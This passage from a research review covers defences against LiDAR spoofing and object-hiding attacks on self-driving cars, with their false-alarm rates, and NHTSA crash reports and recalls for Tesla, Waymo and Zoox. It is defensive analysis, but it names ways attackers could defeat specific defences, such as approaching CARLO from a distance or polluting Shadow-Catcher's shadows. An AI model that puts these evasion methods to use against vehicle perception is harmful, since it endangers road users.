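If a LiDAR is mounted 1.8 metres above the ground, an object 0.9 metres tall and 8 metres away should leave a shadow behind it, an 8-metre stretch of ground without points. Shadow-Catcher tests whether an object is real by looking for points in a thin layer above that ground. Points close to the object or along the middle of the shadow count most, because noise rarely causes them. In 120 KITTI scenes, the researchers found shadows behind 597 of 607 objects. Most false alarms came from real objects with something larger behind them.

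However, a dense enough fake object makes its own shadow, because every false point replaces the real one behind it. Hau, Demetriou and colleagues calculated that 200 false points could not do this convincingly within 10 metres, where real cars and the ground return too many points, but could do so farther away. They also wrote that no defence would be viable against an attacker who could match the LiDAR's point density.

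*Exorcising "Wraith"* (2023) describes a defence that checks an object piece by piece. A network scores how much each part resembles part of a real object at that distance, and the software rejects the object if most parts score badly. In most tests, this removed at least 70% of the false cars that three known attacks created.

Shadows can also reveal a real object that a detector has missed. Hau and Demetriou (2022), in *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, search the point cloud for empty regions and infer what caused them. According to Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Real-Time Defense against Object-Based LiDAR Attacks in Autonomous Driving*, this takes tens of seconds per scene on average, which is far too long for a moving car.

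### Checks over time

A false object may look solid in one scan but be absent from earlier ones. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) describes 3D-TC2, a method that checks for this. One network detects objects in the current scan, while another uses the previous 20 scans to predict what should occupy each cell of an overhead grid. The software flags any car detected where the prediction is mostly empty road.

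The researchers inserted one false object into each of 362 nuScenes scans. 3D-TC2 caught 98% of the false cars but only about half of the false pedestrians, as the prediction network often fails to recognise even real pedestrians. The network does even worse with cyclists. In unaltered scans, it correctly predicted at most 10% of the cells in real cyclists' boxes, so 3D-TC2 has little basis for telling a false cyclist from a real one.

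Cho, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *ADoPT*, compare the points directly instead of using bounding boxes. Their software estimates how each cluster of points has been moving, projects the last ten scans forward to the present and overlays them on the new scan. A cluster with no predicted points in it is suspect. This worked much better for small objects, detecting 95% of false pedestrians.

ADoPT's results depend on how many points make a cluster and how close together they must be. Cho and colleagues tuned these settings separately for dense and sparse fakes to get the best result against each, but on the road the type of attack wouldn't be known in advance. The method also took 2.1 seconds per scan, during which a car at 50 kilometres per hour covers 29 metres. A faster version took 0.7 seconds and kept about 87% of the accuracy.

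Both studies inserted the false object into a single scan, which is the easiest case for these methods. If an attacker keeps the object in place, it becomes part of the scan history. Cho and colleagues suggest deleting flagged points immediately so that the history for the next scan does not include them. But with a delay of 2.1 seconds, 21 more scans arrive before the first check finishes. The history covers only ten scans, so the false object could be in all of them by then.

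### False alarms at ten scans a second

The table gives the results of the original tests, except where it mentions a retest.

| Defence | False objects | Detected | False alarms | Processing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLO | Cars, up to 200 points | About 95% | At most 0.5% of all alarms | 8.5 ms per vehicle |
| Shadow-Catcher | Cars, pedestrians and cyclists, up to 200 points | 94% | 6.9% of real objects | 3–21 ms per object |
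| 3D-TC2 | The same, in one scan | Cars 98%, pedestrians 47–57% | 16–21% of scans, in Cho and colleagues' retest | 24 ms per scan |
| ADoPT, dense fakes | The same, in one scan | 95–98% | 4.5% of scans | 2.1 s per scan |
| ADoPT, sparse fakes | Cars, up to 64 points, in one scan | 85% | 9.3% of scans | 2.1 s per scan |

A LiDAR that completes ten scans a second produces 36,000 an hour. At its lower false-alarm rate of 4.5%, ADoPT would raise 1,620 false alarms in every hour of ordinary driving. If a car meets one three-second attack in 1,000 hours, ADoPT might flag 29 of the 30 attacked scans, but it would also flag 1.62 million ordinary ones, or about 56,000 false alarms for each true one.

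The other rates need converting before they can be compared. Shadow-Catcher's 6.9% is per object, and the KITTI scenes contained about five objects each. If the errors are independent, about 30% of scenes would have at least one false alarm. CARLO's figure looks much lower because Sun and colleagues put a false car in every scene, so true alarms far outnumbered false ones. On a road with no attacker, the same performance would produce roughly one false alarm in 200 scenes, or 170 an hour. This rate is less serious than it looks, because all the false alarms concerned cars at least 40 metres away.

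Waiting for several alarms in a row can reduce false alarms. If errors were independent, a false-alarm rate of 4.5% would produce three in a row about three times an hour, and five in a row about once in 150 hours. But the errors are not independent, because a wall or hedge that confuses the software in one scan is still there in the next. Waiting works particularly badly for checks that compare scans over time, because a false object is new only in its first scan and may never trigger a second alarm.

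The harm from a false alarm depends on how the vehicle responds. If the software deletes every flagged object, a false alarm can erase a real pedestrian. If the vehicle brakes for flagged objects anyway, the attack still succeeds. You et al. recommend putting collision avoidance first when the check may be wrong, and suggest that investigators could also run the check on recorded data after an incident. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) notes that most defences cover only perception, and examines whether the safety controller can still keep the vehicle safe when those defences fail.

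Adding sensors does not necessarily reduce false alarms. *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (2023) describes LIFE, a system that looks for disagreements between camera and LiDAR. It raises more false alarms because ordinary errors in either sensor's data, which are common with distant objects, can trigger them.

### Adversarial training and purification

Adversarial training changes the detector or classifier itself. During training, the developer repeatedly searches for the most harmful allowed change to each example, then adjusts the network to give the right answer anyway:

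minimise over θ the average of max E(F(x + δ; θ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, and the other symbols mean the same as before. The inner search needs a limit ε on the size of the change, but spoofing has no natural limit of this kind because the false points can be metres from any real surface.

Sun and colleagues therefore tried a simpler version in their 2020 study. They added two false cars of 60 points to every KITTI training scene and retrained two detectors. The attack's success rate fell only from 83.6% to 70.1% on PointPillars, and from 88.3% to 79.7% on PointRCNN. Both detectors also lost more than 10% of their performance on the hardest real cars, many of them partly hidden, because a network that learns to reject sparse cars also tends to reject partly hidden ones. A redesigned network worked better. It first scores each point in the LiDAR's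 own view of the scene, where gaps between false points are obvious. This cut average attack success to about 2.3%, while average precision for moderately difficult cars fell by 2 to 3 percentage points.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *A Critical Revisit of Adversarial Robustness in 3D Point Cloud Recognition* that adversarial training of classifiers had looked more effective than it was. Training had caused gradient obfuscation, which makes the gradients less useful for finding input changes that cause misclassification but doesn't remove those changes. Ordinary white-box attacks fail because they follow the gradients, but stronger attacks still succeed.

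Researchers turned to purification, which cleans the classifier's input without changing the classifier. The software first adds enough random noise to the point cloud to mask the attacker's careful adjustments. A diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from data, then removes the noise in steps. If the attacker moved points by 1 centimetre and the noise moves them by 5, little of the attack survives. Purification works less well against a false car in the middle of an empty road, because noise of a few centimetres barely alters it.

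Cai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models-Based Purification for Common Corruptions on Robust 3D Object Detection*, applied the idea to whole LiDAR scans with a system called LiDARPure. They report better detection than with earlier methods, but only on common corruptions. This is evidence of robustness to bad data, but little evidence of robustness to an attacker who designs the change to survive cleaning. Speed is another concern with such models. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Depth Priors-informed Purification Defense for Car-Borne LiDAR Vehicle Detection*, report protection comparable to that of the best neural-network methods with little computation.

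Zhang, Liu and colleagues defend against attackers who hide a parked car from the detector by placing objects around it. Attackers can use almost any object, but the shape of cars varies little, so the researchers trained a network on that. When the LiDAR records a car-like cluster of points on the road ahead but the detector finds nothing there, the network estimates the surface of the car that might be inside. The software deletes points too far from that surface and runs the detector again on the cleaned scan. The vehicle doesn't brake for an unexplained cluster alone, because billboards, snow and fog also cause such clusters.

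The researchers report high detection rates with minimal delay, both in simulation and in real-world tests. An earlier method that searched for the attacker's objects took several seconds per scan. The defence covers only hidden vehicles, and it needs the vehicle's points to be in the scan, so it can't help if a laser has removed those points.

Recovering points that an attacker's laser has removed requires data from an earlier stage of processing. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* presents PULSAR-Net, which uses the full waveform of the returning light. A LiDAR normally discards this waveform once it has calculated a distance. PULSAR-Net recovered more than 82% of the points. In a production-ready LiDAR, reconstruction succeeded in 92% of stationary tests and 73% of driving tests, although the network had trained only on synthetic data. Few other defences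 have been tested on a moving vehicle.

### Certified robustness

A certified defence is proven to work against any attack method, as long as the change to the input is small enough. Liu and Hu credit one such defence, apparently PointGuard, with producing the first robust point-cloud classifier. PointGuard classifies many small random samples of the cloud and chooses the final label by vote.

Suppose a cloud has n points, each sample contains k of them, and an attacker changes r points. The share of samples that contain no changed point is

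q = C(n − r, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k points from n. Those samples vote exactly as before. At worst, all the others switch from the winning class to the runner-up. If the winner originally had a share p₁ of the votes and the runner-up p₂, the result can't change as long as

p₁ − p₂ > 2(1 − q)

With 1,024 points and samples of 16, a unanimous vote is safe against any change to up to 43 points. If the original vote was 80% to 20%, the limit is 22. Larger samples usually make each vote more accurate but are more likely to include a changed point. With samples of 64, the limit is only 10 even for a unanimous vote. The software cannot try every possible sample, so it estimates the vote shares from many of them, and the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence.

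Such a guarantee rules out the classifier attacks that alter a dozen or so points, but it has little bearing on spoofing. If an attacker adds 200 points to an object with 1,024, about 94% of the samples contain at least one added point. A false car consists entirely of the attacker's points, so every sample does too, and the vote for "car" may well be unanimous.

The repeated classification also takes time. Certified detection of objects despite printed patches has the same problem, because the extra computing can make a detector miss its deadline. *ARES*, a system for cameras, addresses this by running in a faster, less secure mode by default.

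### Adaptive attacks and fair tests

An adaptive attack takes the defence into account. Sun and colleagues tried one against CARLO, searching for false points that would make the detector draw a smaller box, with less free space inside it. The attack failed, but the search could only shift and rotate the whole pattern of points, and the false car still had to appear 5 to 8 metres ahead.

Hallyburton and colleagues put the false car farther away, where real cars also return few LiDAR points. At that distance, the attack worked about as well as it would have without CARLO. The false car could then approach over many scans, so that the vehicle was already tracking it by the time it came close enough for CARLO to reject it. The attacker needed to know only the range at which CARLO works, not its parameters.

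Changing the dataset was just as damaging. When Cho and colleagues ran CARLO on nuScenes, it flagged 48.0% of scans with a dense false car and 47.2% of scans with no attack, so its alarms barely distinguished the two. One likely reason is that real cars look sparser in nuScenes, which was recorded with a 32-laser LiDAR, than in KITTI, which used 64 lasers.

Defences can also give an attacker new opportunities. Cao and colleagues found that CARLO caused additional missed objects in removal attacks. If a laser erases most of a real car's points but the detector still finds the car, CARLO may mistake the remaining points for a sparse fake and discard the car. Similarly, an attacker could put false points into a real pedestrian's shadow so that the pedestrian is classed as fake by Shadow-Catcher. Shadow-Catcher's designers added a classifier to tell these polluted shadows from the shadows of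 false objects, which usually contain several dense clusters of points. In their analysis, even an attacker who knew the classifier and could place every point perfectly needed at least 200 points to defeat it.

A common defence for classifiers deletes outliers, points that stick out from the surface. Liu and Hu's attack leaves few outliers, and they report that it withstands several existing defences. According to Zhang, Liu and colleagues, the earlier method for finding objects around a hidden car assumes that the attacker uses no more objects than necessary, so a few extra ones might defeat it.

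A fair test needs an attacker who knows the defence, including its thresholds, and uses that knowledge. For 3D-TC2, You and colleagues define such an attacker, but in their experiments they insert an object into a single scan, an approach that someone who understood the method would avoid. Tests of adversarial training should include attacks that do not depend on gradients. Yu, Li and colleagues report that PhySense, which checks the properties of objects and the relations between them over time, withstood adaptive attacks. They also tested it in real driving.

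A realistic test also limits the attacker to what is physically possible. On the road, false echoes stay on the laser's path and aiming is imperfect, so a defence that would work there may fail a test that lets the attacker move any point in any direction. These limits change as equipment improves, so a result is most useful when it includes how much capability the attacker would need. For example, Shadow-Catcher's threshold of 200 points can still be compared with newer measurements. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues far exceeded it on the VLP-16 but fell short of it on the Hesai XT32, which uses fingerprinting.

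## Reports from vehicles in ordinary use

Glare, smoke, shadows and thin obstacles on public roads can cause errors without any attacker, and some of these errors resemble those produced in experiments. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) collects crash reports on automated vehicles, investigates possible defects and publishes recalls. According to a 2026 letter from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment*, NHTSA's reporting order is the only national crash-reporting requirement for such vehicles.

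### What companies have to report

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, issued in 2021 and last amended in June 2025, requires companies to report certain crashes if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The rules are stricter for automated driving systems, which are meant to drive without human help, than for Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed but needs an attentive driver.

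| | Level 2 driver assistance | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| Serious crashes | Reported after a death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable person | The same, and also if a vehicle needs towing |
| Minor crashes | Not reported | Reported if damage probably exceeds $1,000, if no other vehicle was involved, or if the automated vehicle struck something |
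| Expected reports a year | 3,704 | 5,425 |

The yearly figures are estimates from NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), although the agency says the Level 2 figure matches the reports it has received under the current rules. Such totals are of little use for judging perception, because they can include both a robotaxi that another car hit at a red light and one that failed to detect a wall. This also applies to the 617 reported crashes between July 2021 and May 2024 that Khan and colleagues cite as evidence that accidents are increasing.

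The order doesn't cover near misses or cases where the automation prevented a collision. Companies also don't have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far these travel, so crash rates can't be calculated from the data. Suppose one company's vehicles have 100 crashes in 50 million kilometres and another's have 20 in 5 million. The first company has five times as many crashes but half the crash rate. In 2026 NHTSA decided against adding near misses and mileage, because it uses the reports as an early warning of defects and can ask for more data when it investigates.

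Some crashes that meet the criteria are missing too. Most Level 2 vehicles belong to private owners, and a manufacturer may not hear of a crash unless the car transmits data or the owner gets in touch. A company with better data collection can therefore appear to have more crashes. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Markey, even Tesla's automated reporting receives nothing if a crash destroys the car's communication system, so the most serious crashes may be undercounted.

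Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep the written description of a crash confidential. That description is often the only part of a report that could explain what the sensors recorded.

### Glare and dust in a camera-only system

The strongest field evidence of a perception failure concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Level 2 system that relies entirely on cameras. NHTSA began investigating four crashes in poor visibility in October 2024. By March 2026, when the investigation moved to a more detailed stage, it covered nine crashes, one of them fatal, and an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

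When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added software to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated and warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this software either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or did not warn the driver until just before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar surroundings. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

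A hiding attack has the same effect. Natural glare can easily last long enough to defeat tracking. When a car drives towards a low sun, the light may shine into its cameras for minutes, whereas a roadside lamp affects them only while the car passes it.

Tesla has since updated the warning software. The update might have affected three of the nine crashes, according to the company's analysis. NHTSA also notes that Tesla announced a "direct photon-counting" method in April 2025 and said it eliminates the degradation caused by glare. The agency did not know when Tesla had installed the update or in which cars.

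In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for evidence on FSD's performance, including how far away it can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare compared with clear conditions, how soon it warns the driver, and which conditions it cannot recognise at all (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). The agency also requested material related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. Tesla's answers could provide a measured baseline for a commercial system in bad visibility, which most attack studies lack.

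The count of nine crashes may be too low. Tesla said limitations in its data and labelling prevented a consistent search for such crashes, and NHTSA is examining six more incidents. The agency has asked for the distance driven in each mode since July 2024. A meaningful crash rate would also require knowing how much of the driving took place in glare, fog or dust.

### Braking with nothing ahead

Even without an attack, a car may brake as if an obstacle were ahead when there is none, which is known as "phantom braking". NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closes a four-year investigation of 695,000 Teslas from the 2021 and 2022 model years. Drivers typically reported that the car slowed by 16 to 32 kilometres per hour within one to three seconds on a fast road, with no vehicle ahead in the lane. Many described sunny conditions with shadows on the road.

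After removing duplicates, NHTSA counted about 25,900 incidents, or 37 for every 1,000 cars. It identified no collisions or injuries. The agency did not establish that the software had detected a false obstacle, but it found that some of the data was consistent with the change from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021.

These incidents help in judging experiments in which an attack makes a car brake. Sudden braking can evidently happen thousands of times without a known crash, but the drivers usually overrode it by pressing the accelerator, and the cars neither stopped completely nor left their lanes. A driverless car has nobody to override the braking, and an attacker could trigger it when another vehicle was close behind.

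Complaints are also an uneven measure of how often the problem occurred, since they rose around the time of a related recall, the opening of the investigation and news coverage. Tesla released software changes in February and March 2022, and the number of incidents eventually fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The changes may have fixed the problem, but drivers may also have become less inclined to report it.

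### Robotaxi recalls

Automated driving systems typically use several kinds of sensor, so their failures are better evidence of what can go wrong despite sensor fusion. The table lists five recent recalls. The vehicle counts include all vehicles running the affected software, far more than the number that failed.

| Recall | Vehicles | Events described | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, May 2025 | 1,212 | 16 collisions, no injuries | Chains, gates and similar barriers |
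| Waymo, May 2026 | 3,791 | 1 | A flooded road |
| Waymo, July 2026 | 3,871 | 13 | Freeway construction zones |
| Zoox, July 2026 | 105 | 1, no injuries | Heavy smoke |
| Waymo, November 2026 | 4,488 | 11, no collisions or injuries | Closed freeway lanes |

Waymo vehicles collided with chains and gates between December 2022 and December 2024. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) does not specify whether the software detected the barriers badly or detected them correctly and responded badly. Chains are difficult for LiDAR to detect. Beams 0.2 degrees apart are 7 centimetres apart at 20 metres, so a chain 2 centimetres thick can hang between two of them, but the report does not establish whether this happened in the Waymo collisions.

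According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty Waymo on a flooded road detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. Perception did not fail here, so an experiment that measured only the detector's output would have recorded a success.

Smoke is a clearer case because it can obscure a scene for cameras and LiDAR at once, which few experimental attacks do. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes an empty Zoox robotaxi that drove into a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke in June 2026. The robotaxi braked hard while trying to steer away, then stopped. Firefighters had not yet put out cones. Zoox found no similar event in its records, but recalled the software because it might not detect and respond to heavy smoke.

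The construction zone incidents are harder to interpret. In April 2026, Waymo vehicles in Phoenix passed signs for closed ramps six times. On one day in May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software may have failed to recognise the zones, given more weight to avoiding other hazards, or both.

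The seven cars ran the same software and made the same kind of mistake. This natural example illustrates why an object that misleads one robotaxi could mislead others in the fleet, whereas human drivers would react more variably.

Waymo finished updating the software in late June to improve its recognition of construction zones and its priorities. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and another three on November 9. California then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company stopped using freeways nationwide. Waymo was still working on a remedy when it announced the recall, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

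The second November recall followed a collision at an intersection. A Waymo had been following a police officer's directions when something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Detection may have been correct in each frame, since the officer really was hidden, but the vehicle also had to retain the instruction while the officer was out of view.

### Interference between sensors

Interference from other vehicles' sensors, such as stray LiDAR pulses or radar chirps, would be hard to find in these records because the reporting form mainly covers the vehicle, the road and the crash. Interference would probably appear only if the company diagnosed it and mentioned it in the written description.

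Most interference would also cause no crash to report. Tracking usually discards a few stray points in one scan, and a brief loss of radar detections may have no effect if the camera still detects the car ahead. The absence of such cases from recall reports is therefore weak evidence about how often sensors interfere with one another.

### Deliberate interference

Neither the companies nor NHTSA attributed a failure to an attacker in any of these recalls and investigations. This is only weak evidence that no attacker was involved, because they were looking for defects in the vehicles.

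The reporting rules would also miss many of the effects that researchers have produced. If a false wall makes a robotaxi stop and nobody hits the car, the company has no crash to report. The same applies to robotaxis that protesters in San Francisco immobilised in 2023 by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. The protesters didn't need to know anything about the perception software, and they couldn't control where the car would go. Their protest is evidence that people will deliberately obstruct these vehicles, but not that anyone has used a designed pattern or a false laser signal on the road.

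A crash report may not show whether the cause was an attack or an accident. If a camera system fails to detect the car ahead in bright light, the software may record the same missing detection whether the light came from the sun or an attacker's lamp. Video could show the difference, and NHTSA has asked Tesla for video and vehicle logs. A printed pattern would be harder to recognise afterwards, especially if it looked like an ordinary road marking. Investigators would have to suspect the marking and then test whether the system still failed without it.

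Jamming of satellite navigation should be counted separately because it removes a position signal but leaves the data from cameras, LiDAR and radar unchanged. Even frequent jamming would not show that attacks on these sensors are common. NHTSA's records cover only road vehicles. For drones, the user logs that Kim and colleagues analysed show which configurations an attack could affect, but not whether any attacks had occurred.

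### How the failures compare with experiments

Field reports match laboratory results most closely on the effect of strong light on cameras. In both, the image deteriorates, the software fails to detect something important, and the driver or the rest of the system may receive no useful warning. Ordinary repeating patterns, such as the bars of a fence, can also mislead a stereo camera, as the University of Florida researchers point out. None of the recalls or investigations describes a false car made of LiDAR points or a false radar target, and the evidence for those comes from experiments.

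Experiments identify causes better than reports from ordinary use, because a researcher can remove the pattern or switch off the laser and repeat the run, while NHTSA usually has one crash and whatever data the car saved. Waymo did not specify whether the failures with chains and gates were in detection or response, or whether those in construction zones were in recognition or in how the car set priorities. Counting every robotaxi recall as a perception failure would therefore overstate the number of such failures.

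Records from ordinary use are better evidence of consequences because they involve commercial software, real traffic and drivers who may or may not react in time. The FSD investigation includes a death, while the far more numerous phantom-braking incidents include no known collision. The systems and conditions differ, but the contrast fits the expectation that failing to detect a real vehicle is more dangerous than briefly braking for one that isn't there.

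Natural failures also indicate the least an attacker might achieve. FSD lost track of vehicles ahead when sun and dust were present, though neither was chosen to exploit its network. An attacker who could control the light's direction and timing might cause the same error more reliably. A system that does not detect when glare has impaired its cameras is also unlikely to detect deliberate impairment, so better detection of poor visibility would help against both.
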